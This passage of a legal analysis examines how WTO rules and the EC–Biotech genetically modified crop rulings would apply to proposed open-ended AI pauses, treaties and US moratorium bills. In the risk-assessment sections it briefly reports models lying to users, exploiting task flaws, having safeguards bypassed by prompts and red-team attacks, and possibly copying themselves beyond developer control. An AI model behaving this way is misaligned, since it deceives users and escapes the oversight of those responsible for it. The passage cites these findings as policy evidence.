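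Peru has gone further than Mexico. In 2011 its legislature adopted a ten-year moratorium on importing and producing genetically modified seeds and animals, which it later extended to the end of 2035. Manrique de Lara Seminario's *Legal Analysis of the Import Ban on GMO under the SPS Agreement* reports that the moratorium has discouraged investment in plant research and kept a moth-resistant potato developed in Peru off the market. The effect on research could matter legally, because a government that relies on Article 5.7 has to seek more information, which is harder to get when research is discouraged. No WTO panel has ruled on Peru's moratorium, which, unlike the EU's, is a published law with an end date.

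### The tests in 2006 and in 2026

| Test | *EC–Biotech* in 2006 | Position in 2026 | Effect on governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a halt to approvals need a scientific basis? | No, if it is only a choice about procedure | Probably yes, if the government halts approvals for a health reason on the SPS list | Stricter |
| When is a delay undue? | When the government loses time without a justification | Much the same, but an excessive or disproportionate delay also counts | Slightly stricter |
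| Can evidence be insufficient after a favourable assessment? | In effect, no | Yes, if credible new evidence casts doubt on the assessment | Looser |
| Does the level of protection affect whether evidence is sufficient? | No | It can affect what the government needs to study, but not the answer | Looser |
| What must a risk assessment do? | Evaluate the risk, not just list possible harms | The same, with expert estimates explained; panels defer more to coherent reasoning, including minority views | Mixed |
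| How long can a provisional measure last? | For a reasonable period that depends on the case, under earlier rulings | The same | Unchanged |
| When is a milder alternative good enough? | When it achieves the chosen level of protection, under earlier rulings | The same, but the level can include aims without a number | Looser |

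## 2023 to 2026: AI pauses proposed and the trade rules they would meet

The disputes described so far concerned food, plants and animals. An AI pause would stop other activities, such as training a model or building a data centre, and trade law applies to some of these more easily than others. It also matters whether the pause is open-ended, with no end date and no condition for lifting it that anyone is required to test.

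### Letters and statements

In 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and business leaders, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter asking AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. If the laboratories did not pause, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", as Sen. Bernie Sanders's office recalls in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The letter set no maximum length for the pause, so a government moratorium on those terms alone would have been open-ended.

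An October 2025 statement signed by tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how many dissenters would be too many. A prohibition copied from it would also be open-ended, even with these conditions for lifting it.

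Neither text is binding, so no government could challenge either at the WTO. But legislators have drawn on them. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of an American bill, quotes the 2025 statement.

### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 25 March 2026, and a House version followed in June. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. These include any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any that can draw more than 20 megawatts and uses high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect people from the dangers of AI.

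The moratorium on data centres would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Nobody can force Congress to pass it, so the moratorium would be open-ended. In 1999, the five European governments similarly tied their suspension of crop approvals to laws that did not yet exist.

Other proposals to stop data centres have different motives. TechRadar's *‘Our corrupt, AI-addicted President cannot be allowed to sacrifice our federal lands’* describes a bill from August 2026 that would permanently ban data centres from federal land to protect the environment. In November, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centres after a backlash over energy costs and the environment, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The motive can matter in a trade dispute, because a government trying to hold down electricity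 bills could not easily rely on an exception for protecting human life.

The broadest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced other systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy those systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

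The permanent ban could affect existing products. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a document from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, it would cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models that companies already sell abroad might fit this description. Unlike a ban on future technology, a ban on these models would reduce exporters' current revenue, giving them a reason to ask their governments to bring a WTO case.

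The temporary pause is harder to classify. Unlike the data centre bill, it assigns a public body a task, since the pause would lift once the department wrote its rules. But unless the department had a deadline, the pause could last as long as officials took.

### Draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has proposed stopping AI development worldwide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argued for halting frontier AI development until researchers had "justified confidence" that it could resume without catastrophic risk. They thought this might take decades. Later that year, their team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

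The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition. The treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several existing models exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these models, which means much of today's trade in AI services could continue.

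The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would soon make a fixed limit on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's model in five years with 1/243 of the computation. To help inspectors track chips, the treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

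Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong research field with a record, over years, of solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend;
- established agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project to continue development with due caution.

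They leave the details open to debate and add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first. They set no short deadline because, they argue, nobody knows how hard alignment is, and five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asked how such a treaty should end. He reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied country can leave.

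Finke judged possible conditions for lifting a pause by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a precedent. The first two criteria often conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed period has expired, but AI may not have become safe by then. Progress in safety research tracks the danger better but is harder to measure. For example, a treaty might require a model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke cites a test in which paid attackers worked for 3,000 hours and none defeated a system on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days.

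Finke recommends that the treaty last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for lifting the restrictions. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke prefers this to waiting for a period without AI accidents, because somebody who wanted to prolong the restrictions could cause one. Finke also prefers it to deferring to a council of experts, because governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter. A country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members would have time to react if a non-member started one.

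| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter, if governments acted | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | No stated limit after the first six months | Yes |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Yes |
| MIRI draft treaty | Large training runs and related research | Safety conditions still open to debate | Yes, unless the parties agree who must test the conditions |
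| Finke's treaty terms | Training above a computing limit | Agreed conditions, or expiry after five to seven years | No |
| Data centre bill | Construction and upgrading of AI data centres | A comprehensive AI law | Yes |
| Superintelligence bill: ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Nothing | Yes, by design |
| Superintelligence bill: pause | Development of other advanced AI | Rules from a new department | Depends on whether the department has a deadline |

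### Government powers already in force

None of these proposals is law, but some governments already have powers over AI models. China comes closest to an approval system. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator before they open to the public, so officials could delay a service by not acting. The EU's power under its AI Act applies to models already on sale. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. It can evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

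Unlike a genetically modified crop, a general-purpose AI model needs no approval before sale in the EU, so it stays on sale if the Commission does nothing. The Commission can stop sales only by making a decision about that model and giving reasons, and the company can challenge the decision in court. The EU therefore could not use this power to repeat the unwritten moratorium of 1999.

Some other AI products do need a check before sale. Sekine (2024) explains in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that the Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in products such as lifts, toys or medical devices that already require an outside assessment. An assessor who never finished could delay one of these products much as national authorities delayed GM maize. The Act also bans some practices, including the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases.

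### When a company pauses by itself

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI announced two pauses in its own work. WTO treaties bind governments, not companies, so no country could bring a WTO case over these pauses, even if its businesses had been waiting for the next model.

This changes if a government is behind the company's decision. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan for restricting exports of computer chips, although the government had mostly relied on guidance to manufacturers and close monitoring instead of binding orders. *EC–Biotech* also shows that a complainant can prove an unwritten policy if it has evidence. Howse describes how difficult such evidence has been to get with China, where outsiders often cannot tell whether a private company is responding to the market or to pressure from the Communist Party.

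The distinction could matter because some executives say they would slow down only if others did too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused. Governments would probably have to arrange such a joint pause, and their role in it could be challenged.

### Which treaty applies

The WTO has no agreement on AI, so a complainant would have to use existing WTO rules, which Sekine considers poorly suited to the technology.

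| What the government stops | Rules most likely to apply | What a panel would ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of goods containing AI, such as robots | TBT Agreement and GATT | Does the rule discriminate, or restrict trade more than necessary? |
| Use of a foreign model over the internet | GATS | Has the country promised to open that service? |
| Exports of AI chips | GATT | Does an exception cover the restriction? |
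| Construction of data centres | GATS, if foreign companies supply services from them | Has the country promised to let them operate there? |
| Training of models at home | Often none | Does the ban affect any foreign supplier? |

The SPS Agreement would rarely apply, because it covers only a closed list of risks from pests, diseases and unsafe food or feed, and an AI model is none of these. A government that paused AI would therefore usually not have to base the pause on a risk assessment, the requirement that decided the case against the nine national bans. The other treaties have their own tests.

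### Goods that contain AI

A country might bar the sale of household robots controlled by any model above a certain computing limit. Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation like this must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security, "taking account of the risks non-fulfilment would create". The quoted phrase helps a government that fears a catastrophe, because a milder rule is a poor alternative if it might fail and failure would be disastrous.

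Article 2.3 is more of a problem for an open-ended pause. It bars a government from keeping a technical regulation if the circumstances that led to it no longer exist, or if the government could deal with changed circumstances in a less restrictive way. The article sets no timetable for reviews, but an exporter could argue after some years that safety methods had improved and the ban was no longer justified.

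If the robots instead needed a certificate, the applicable rule would be Article 5.2.1, the TBT counterpart of the SPS rule against undue delay. It requires governments to carry out such checks "as expeditiously as possible" and not to put imports behind domestic products in the queue. This wording sounds stricter than the SPS rule, but a panel would still have to decide how quickly a government could carefully examine a robot.

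The TBT Agreement also sets procedural requirements. Azevedo (2025) considers them in *From Transparency to Standards*, an article on the treaty's role as AI regulations multiply. Governments generally have to notify other members of a draft regulation that could significantly affect trade and give them time to comment, though they may act first in an emergency. If a pause were unwritten, other members would have no draft to comment on.

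A plain ban might not be a technical regulation. The treaty defines one as a mandatory document that lays down the characteristics of products or related production methods. In 2001, the Appellate Body held that a French ban on products containing asbestos met this definition, but suggested that a ban on the raw fibres alone might not. By the same reasoning, a rule that robots must not contain certain models probably lays down a product characteristic, but a ban on all household robots may not. If it doesn't, a complainant would have to rely on the GATT.

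The GATT forbids import bans, but if a country also bans the sale of similar domestic products, a panel will normally ask only whether it treats the imports less favourably. A pause that applied equally to robots from every country would have a good chance of passing. The GATT is stricter about exports. Article XI prohibits most restrictions on them, including limits on chips, so both the data centre bill and the MIRI treaty would need an exception for their export controls. China filed a WTO complaint about American controls on advanced chips in December 2022.

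### Models sold over the internet

Most customers use AI models through a website or an app, without buying a physical product. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that governments should therefore treat generative AI as a service, and that classifying it generally as a good is untenable. The classification matters because the GATT's rules on import bans cover all goods, while some of the most important GATS rules cover only the services that a country has promised to open.

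Each WTO member lists those services in a schedule, along with how foreigners may supply them. Most members wrote their schedules in the 1990s, without chatbots in mind. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* (Chen 2025) explains why these old promises may still apply. Antigua had complained that the United States prevented Antiguan companies from offering online gambling to Americans. The United States had promised to open "other recreational services", and the panel read this to include online gambling. It held that a promise to allow supply from abroad covers every means of delivery unless otherwise specified in the schedule.

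On this principle, which lawyers call technological neutrality, a country that opened its market to foreign translators may also have opened it to foreign translation software. Three GATS articles would then limit a pause:

- Article XVI, on market access, forbids limits on the number of suppliers or the quantity of services. In the gambling case the Appellate Body treated a complete ban as a quota of zero.
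- Article XVII, on national treatment, forbids a country to treat foreign services less favourably than similar domestic ones.
- Article VI requires reasonable and impartial administration. If a service needs authorisation, officials must tell an applicant their decision within a reasonable period after receiving a complete application.

Article XVI poses the greatest danger to a pause because it can forbid even a ban that treats everyone alike. A government that suspended all advanced models, domestic and foreign, could comply with the national treatment rule and still have imposed a quota of zero on translation services. Article VI matters more for an approval system like the one in the superintelligence bill, since it would apply to an application that officials left undecided.

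A general-purpose model makes these questions harder because it can also draft contracts, answer medical questions and write software. Chen points out that the GATS divides services into sectors and has no obvious place for a product that spans several of them. A country might have opened its translation market to foreign suppliers but not its market for legal advice, so a pause would break its commitments for one use of a model and not the other. It could pause the model only for uses in sectors it had never opened, but supporters of a pause are worried about a danger that doesn't depend on how customers use the model.

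The parties would also dispute whether a pause discriminates against foreign suppliers. Panels usually decide whether two services are alike by asking whether they compete. Chen discusses whether a human translator and a translation program are alike, and a pause raises the same question about large and small models. If a country whose own companies make only small models paused large ones, every affected supplier would be foreign. The government would argue that it had distinguished the models by how dangerous they are, and the suppliers would argue that customers used both kinds for the same work.

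A government can withdraw a commitment it made under the GATS, but it has to negotiate compensation with the countries affected. The treaty has no general emergency clause for services that would let the government suspend the commitment in the meantime.

Scholars have applied these rules mainly to the AI Act's outright bans. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, found that the bans could conflict with both treaties by restricting market access and discriminating between similar products. Fang, in *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性* (on the Act's legality under the GATS), agrees that the bans may conflict with some GATS provisions but thinks the exceptions could excuse them in certain circumstances. A general pause on advanced models would affect far more trade than these bans, which cover narrow practices such as manipulating vulnerable people.

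### Pauses that restrict no trade

A ban on training AI models within a country might not break any trade rule, because it stops a domestic activity before there is anything to sell. Foreign companies may even gain customers. The main exception is that GATS commitments on research or computer services could protect foreign companies that train models or rent out computing power in the country. Similarly, a moratorium on data centres would reduce sales of imported chips without banning their import.

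A purely domestic ban may achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that believed advanced models were dangerous would then have reason to keep out foreign ones, and perhaps to stop exporting the chips used to train them. Both measures would restrict trade directly.

### Life, health and public morals

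A pause that breaks one of these rules may still be lawful under an exception. Both the GATT and the GATS allow measures necessary to protect public morals or human life or health. The GATS also allows measures necessary to maintain public order, but only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A government afraid of losing control over AI could plausibly invoke the exceptions for human life or public order.

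To decide whether a measure is necessary, panels weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They then compare it with reasonably available alternatives. Few aims are more important than preventing mass deaths, so the argument would be mostly about contribution and alternatives. An exporter might propose safety tests before release, and the government would have to explain why these would not give it the protection it wanted.

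A measure must also not be a cover for arbitrary discrimination. The United States failed this test in the gambling case. The Appellate Body accepted that the US laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order, but the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. Similarly, a country that paused foreign models but let a national laboratory sell a comparable one would have trouble defending the pause. Antigua won the gambling case but gained little from it, and Howse uses it as an example of how hard it is for a small country to enforce a ruling against a large one.

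A government's reason for a pause limits which exceptions it can invoke. Chen doubts that any of the GATS general exceptions would clearly justify restrictions meant to protect jobs from AI. A government with several reasons would do better to rely on safety, provided that the pause was designed to address it.

### Essential security

Article XXI of the GATT allows a government to take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies armed forces and a "war or other emergency in international relations". The GATS has a similar exception. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation* calls it "extremely limited", but how limited it is depends on who decides whether those circumstances exist.

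The United States has argued since a dispute with Nicaragua in 1985 that each government decides for itself whether the security exception applies. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, the panel disagreed and held that a panel must determine objectively whether there is an emergency. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Once an emergency exists, the government has wide freedom, but it must state its security interest in good faith, and the measure must be at least a plausible way to protect that interest. Russia met this standard because of its conflict with Ukraine.

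Later panels have found against governments on both points. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no plausible link between that emergency and the Saudi failure to prosecute a broadcaster for piracy. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium. According to Howse, it found that worldwide overcapacity in those industries was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so the ruling never became binding. Howse believes that if a working Appellate Body had upheld the ruling, it would have caused a major crisis between the United States and the WTO.

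These rulings make the exception easier to use for a pause based on rivalry between states than for one based on the technology itself. If two countries were close to conflict over military AI, restrictions between them would fit the panel's description of an emergency. A fear that any developer, including a domestic one, might lose control of a model does not obviously concern international relations. Export controls on chips might also qualify under the clause on supplying armed forces, which does not require an emergency, but a government would have to connect the chips to military use.

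The exception would matter most for a treaty that some countries refused to join. Scher and colleagues want treaty members to press outsiders with export controls and economic sanctions. An outsider that belonged to the WTO would not have agreed to give up its trade rights, so it could file a complaint. Treaty members could avoid much of this problem by acting through the United Nations, because Article XXI also protects action that a government takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain international peace and security. A binding Security Council resolution could create such an obligation, but any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto it.

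## Applying the biotech tests to an open-ended AI pause

No tribunal has ruled on an AI pause, so anyone asking how the biotech tests would apply has to reason from disputes about other products. The answer depends mostly on how the government designs the pause. Take an imaginary country that requires a licence before anyone offers an advanced AI model to its public. In its GATS schedule it has promised to open its computer services to foreign suppliers. Without that promise, a foreign company selling models over the internet would have little to complain about. The country could pause AI in three ways:

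- A, the silent halt: the regulator stops deciding licence applications. It announces nothing, but its officials are waiting for parliament to pass a new AI law.
- B, the threshold ban: parliament forbids anyone to supply a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations until scientists agree that such models are safe. Nobody has the job of deciding whether they agree.
- C, the two-year pause: parliament suspends licences for models above the same limit for two years. The government publishes a risk assessment, pays for research on the questions it leaves open, and must publish a review after 18 months. The suspension then ends unless parliament renews it on the strength of a new assessment.

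The table gives the likely verdicts. They are inferences, not settled law, and a panel could disagree with any of them.

| Question | A: silent halt | B: threshold ban | C: two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it restrict trade? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for two years |
| Which rule matters most? | GATS Article VI, on deciding applications | GATS Article XVI, on market access | Article XVI |
| Is there undue delay? | Almost certainly | No, because no application is pending | Probably not, if the work goes ahead |
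| Is there evidence for it? | The government offers none | Some, but the threshold is hard to justify | Yes, in a published assessment |
| Is there a milder option? | Yes, licences with conditions | Perhaps, such as testing before release | Perhaps, such as exemptions for models that pass tests |
| Does an exception save it? | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably |
| What must the government do if it loses? | Decide the applications | Amend or repeal the ban | Little, if the pause has expired |

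### The silent halt

The silent halt is the kind of AI pause that parallels the EU's moratorium. In both cases, an approval procedure already exists, companies have applications pending, and officials have stopped ruling on them because they want a different law first.

Suppose a foreign company applies for a licence in January and has answered every question by June. The regulator then tells it only that the review continues. In September a minister says at a conference that nobody will get a licence before the new law passes. A complainant could use that remark as the biotech complainants used the five governments' declaration, and add the record of stalled applications. It would not have to argue, as the United States did, about whether an unwritten practice can be a measure, because the GATS definition covers measures in the form of a law, rule, decision, administrative action "or any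 other form".

The SPS rule against undue delay would not apply to an AI model, but the GATS duty to decide a complete application within a reasonable period would. A panel would probably judge whether the period was reasonable much as the biotech panel judged whether a delay was undue, by asking what officials had done with the time. Waiting for parliament would not count as examining the model. The regulator's best defence would be that the application was never complete because some question was still open. The panel would then have to decide whether that question concerned the model's safety.

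Denying that it had stopped deciding applications would also weaken the government's other defences. In USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement at the First Panel Meeting* (2004), the United States pointed out that the EU had written at length about the complexity of biotechnology without ever claiming that it justified a general moratorium. To use the GATS exception for human life, a government has to say what danger the halt guards against and show that the halt is necessary, which it cannot do while telling the panel that it is handling applications as usual.

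As a milder option, the regulator could grant a licence on condition that the company complies with the new law once it is in force, as the biotech panel suggested for labelling. If the model seems too dangerous for that, the regulator can refuse the licence and give reasons.

The complainant might also argue that a regulator that licenses nobody has set a quota of zero, which the GATS forbids in a sector the country has opened. Cho's *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* makes a similar argument about goods, that a moratorium is a ban. The biotech panel avoided that argument by holding that the moratorium was not an SPS measure, but the GATS rule on market access does not depend on that classification. If a panel accepted the argument, the government would have to defend the substance of the halt as well as its timing.

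If the government lost only on delay, it would have to decide the applications but could still refuse them. A company might wait a long time even for a decision. Carlson reports that in the Argentine beef dispute, a request from 2002 was still undecided when the case reached a panel.

### The threshold ban

Under the threshold ban, parliament has already made the decision, so nobody can accuse officials of delaying it. The rule against delay that the EU's moratorium broke therefore does not apply, but the government has to defend the substance of the ban.

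The delay rule would apply again if parliament appointed a body to certify that scientists agreed. A company could then apply for a certificate, and the body would have to answer within a reasonable period. A government that wants to avoid deadlines therefore has a reason not to appoint such a body. But without one, it would struggle to show that the ban lasts no longer than necessary, because no one would be checking whether scientists agreed.

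A ban on all models above the threshold, foreign and domestic, could still be a quota of zero under the GATS. If it also covered robots that run on such models, the GATT's rule on equal treatment would apply to the robots. In *EC–Biotech*, Argentina complained under that rule that the EU treated modified crops worse than ordinary ones of the same kind. The panel dismissed the claim because Argentina had not shown that the difference arose from the crops' foreign origin rather than, for instance, a belief that they were less safe. A government whose threshold happened to affect mostly foreign companies could use the same reasoning. Relying on it would be unwise, though, because the panel skipped the usual first step of deciding whether the products were alike, and in a 2014 dispute over seal products the Appellate Body declined to read a similar test into the GATT rule.

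The ban would probably need an exception, and the government would have to show that the threshold helps protect people. This is difficult because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore propose a low limit. Finke adds that a cap on computation would not stop progress, because developers would still get better data and algorithms. An exporter could cite both to argue that the ban catches safe large models and misses dangerous small ones. The government could reply that computation is one of the few things an inspector can measure before a model exists, and that a rule can reduce a danger without removing it.

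The exporter might propose safety tests before release, or Finke's idea of raising the limit in steps as conditions are met. Either counts as an alternative only if it gives the level of protection the government has chosen. If the government accepts almost no risk of losing control of a model, it can point out that tests miss things, citing Finke's example of a defence that withstood paid attackers but not the public.

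The most vulnerable part of the statute is the phrase "until scientists agree". Finke warns that companies would work hard to meet any condition for lifting restrictions, whatever its purpose, while others might try to keep the restrictions after AI became safe. A vague test of scientific agreement would allow both, because companies could fund reassuring research and a few determined dissenters could prevent agreement indefinitely. A panel would want to know what finding would end the ban. If the government could not name one, its claim that the ban was still necessary would become less convincing each year.

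The ban could still survive if the evidence of danger was strong. If the ban did not survive, parliament would have to change the law, or the government could negotiate compensation and withdraw its GATS commitment. Neither would happen quickly, and the ban would remain in force until then.

### The two-year pause

The two-year pause restricts the same trade as the threshold ban, but the government can point to a published assessment of the danger that prompted it, a research programme under way during the pause, and an end date. *EC–Biotech* supports this kind of pause because the panel allowed governments the time they reasonably need to become adequately confident about a product.

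An exporter's best argument would be that the pause covers every large model, including some that do not pose the danger assessed. For example, the assessment might be about models that can carry out cyberattacks, while the exporter sells a large model that only predicts the weather. Parliament could address this objection by letting companies apply for exemptions and requiring officials to decide each application within a set time.

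The pause would probably end before a panel ruled on it. A panel can rule on an expired measure, but a finding that a past pause broke the rules would bring no compensation. Renewal therefore matters most. A pause that parliament extended every two years without new findings would in practice become a threshold ban.

A fixed date also has a drawback for safety. Finke notes that developers who expect the pause to end on time can use the two years to prepare for a burst of development afterwards. They and others would also concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote. Finke still recommends a fixed first period for a treaty.

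### What a risk assessment of AI would contain

The SPS Agreement would not require a risk assessment for any of the three measures. A government would still benefit from having one, because it has to prove that its pause is necessary if it invokes an exception. The rulings on crops, apples and beef suggest what a panel would expect. For a model that might copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control, an assessment could proceed as follows:

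1. Describe the danger and the sequence of events that would lead to it.
2. Test whether current models are able to carry out each step.
3. Test whether they tend to do so when nobody has asked them to.
4. Estimate how often safeguards would fail to stop them.
5. Estimate the damage, and whether anyone could undo it.
6. Compare the risk under each policy the government might adopt.

The available evidence covers parts of this. On the third step, Scher and colleagues (2025) cite cases from laboratories and ordinary use in which models lied to users or exploited flaws in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent it. On the fourth, they report that people could fairly easily write prompts that got around a model's safeguards. The attack tests Finke described in 2026 support this, though they also suggest that some defences had become much harder to break.

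The biotech panel would probably have treated these findings as it treated the lacewing studies, as possibly relevant to a risk assessment but not one in themselves. A model that cheats on a programming task shows that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but not how likely a more capable model would be to escape or what would happen next. A risk assessment would have to connect the findings and estimate the likelihood of the whole sequence of events. Mexico lost its dispute over genetically modified corn partly because it offered a database of publications that nobody had analysed in this way.

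Expert forecasts have the opposite problem, because they give a probability without a sequence of events. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. They also quote estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. These numbers are alarming, and a panel would be wrong to ignore them. But survey answers come with no explanation, and in the dispute about New Zealand apples, the Appellate Body expected Australia to explain how its experts had reached their estimates.

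Finke suggests a more useful question for a council of experts: how likely is AI to cause catastrophic harm over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the restrictions? This resembles the SPS standard for pests, which also requires a government to compare the risk under different measures. The council would have to show its reasoning at each step, and governments might still disagree with it about which harms matter most.

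Companies hold much of the information. They have the strongest models before anyone else does and an interest in understating the danger. A WTO panel can ask for information and consult experts, but it cannot force a company to hand over its test results or its staff to testify. A government therefore needs to collect the evidence before a dispute begins, for instance by making disclosure a condition of a licence.

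### Would the evidence count as insufficient?

A government might argue instead that nobody knows enough to make such an assessment. For food and pests, Article 5.7 would then allow it to act provisionally. The GATS and the GATT contain no equivalent right, so a government could not simply apply the same argument to AI. But the case law on Article 5.7 is the WTO's most developed reasoning about acting without enough knowledge, and a panel weighing a precautionary AI pause might well look to it.

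For models that already exist, the evidence is probably sufficient to assess many dangers. Testers can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and can describe the risk in words where they cannot quantify it. Scientific disagreement is a common argument for precaution, but under the 2003 ruling on Japanese apple restrictions it does not make evidence insufficient. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) places extinction from AI among risks whose very existence scientists dispute. That dispute may justify caution, but it would not by itself meet the test in Article 5.7.

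The argument is stronger for models that nobody has built. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems in controlling AI to appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Settling the question by experiment would therefore mean creating the danger first. The lacewing researchers faced a mild form of this problem with field trials.

The kind of uncertainty also matters. *Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement?* distinguishes between not knowing how likely a harm is and not knowing how severe it would be. An advanced model that escaped control might cause anything from an expensive clean-up to extinction, and nobody can reliably estimate the odds of each outcome. If a panel like the one in EC–Biotech wanted likelihoods, it would have little evidence to assess.

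But if ignorance about future models were enough to justify a pause, the pause could last forever, because there will always be a more capable model that nobody has built. The Appellate Body requires some evidence that a risk exists, and expects a government to say what information is missing and how it will look for it. Opponents of AI restrictions would dispute that there is any such evidence. Druzin and colleagues quote the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, which said that a 2024 Californian safety bill would force developers "to engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats". The evidence of models deceiving users makes that description hard to accept, although it does not establish how large the danger is.

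A government could meet the duty to seek information without building a dangerous model, by funding experiments on smaller models and research into how they work internally. Finke describes a proposal to extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and prove mathematically that they satisfy safety requirements. Nobody knows whether this will work for advanced models, but the duty only requires a government to look for answers. A pause that also stopped safety research would fail on this point. Scher and colleagues try to avoid that in their draft treaty by aiming its research restrictions at work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

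### A treaty against a country that has not joined

If the imaginary country paused AI because it had joined an international treaty, and an exporting country outside the treaty brought a WTO case, the treaty would be a weak legal defence. On the biotech panel's reading, panels are required to consider a treaty only if it binds every WTO member.

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China would sign the treaty, and that some countries with a smaller but still significant ability to develop AI might not. Those are the countries whose complaints its members would have to worry about.

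A 2006 ruling on Mexican taxes on soft drinks adds another difficulty. Mexico said it had imposed the taxes to make the United States honour the North American Free Trade Agreement, and relied on a GATT exception for measures that secure compliance with "laws or regulations". The Appellate Body held that this phrase means a country's domestic law and does not cover another country's treaty obligations. Treaty members that restricted trade to punish a member for cheating would face the same objection. If they restricted trade with a country outside the treaty, that country would not even have a treaty obligation for them to enforce.

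The treaty could still help as evidence. If the United States, China and many other governments had accepted costly limits on their own companies, a panel would have trouble dismissing the claimed danger as a pretext for protectionism. The members would also have a stronger case if they had given the outsider a fair chance to join. In the dispute over shrimp imports, the Appellate Body criticised the United States for negotiating seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. In 2001 it upheld the revised American restrictions, after the United States had made a good-faith effort to negotiate a wider agreement.

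Members could also ask the WTO for a waiver. The Kimberley Process is a scheme to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups off the market. In 2003 the WTO waived some GATT rules so that participating governments could refuse rough diamonds from countries outside the scheme. The waiver is a promising model because it settles whether trade restrictions are allowed before a dispute starts. But WTO members normally decide by consensus, and a country that refused to join an AI treaty would have strong reason to object.

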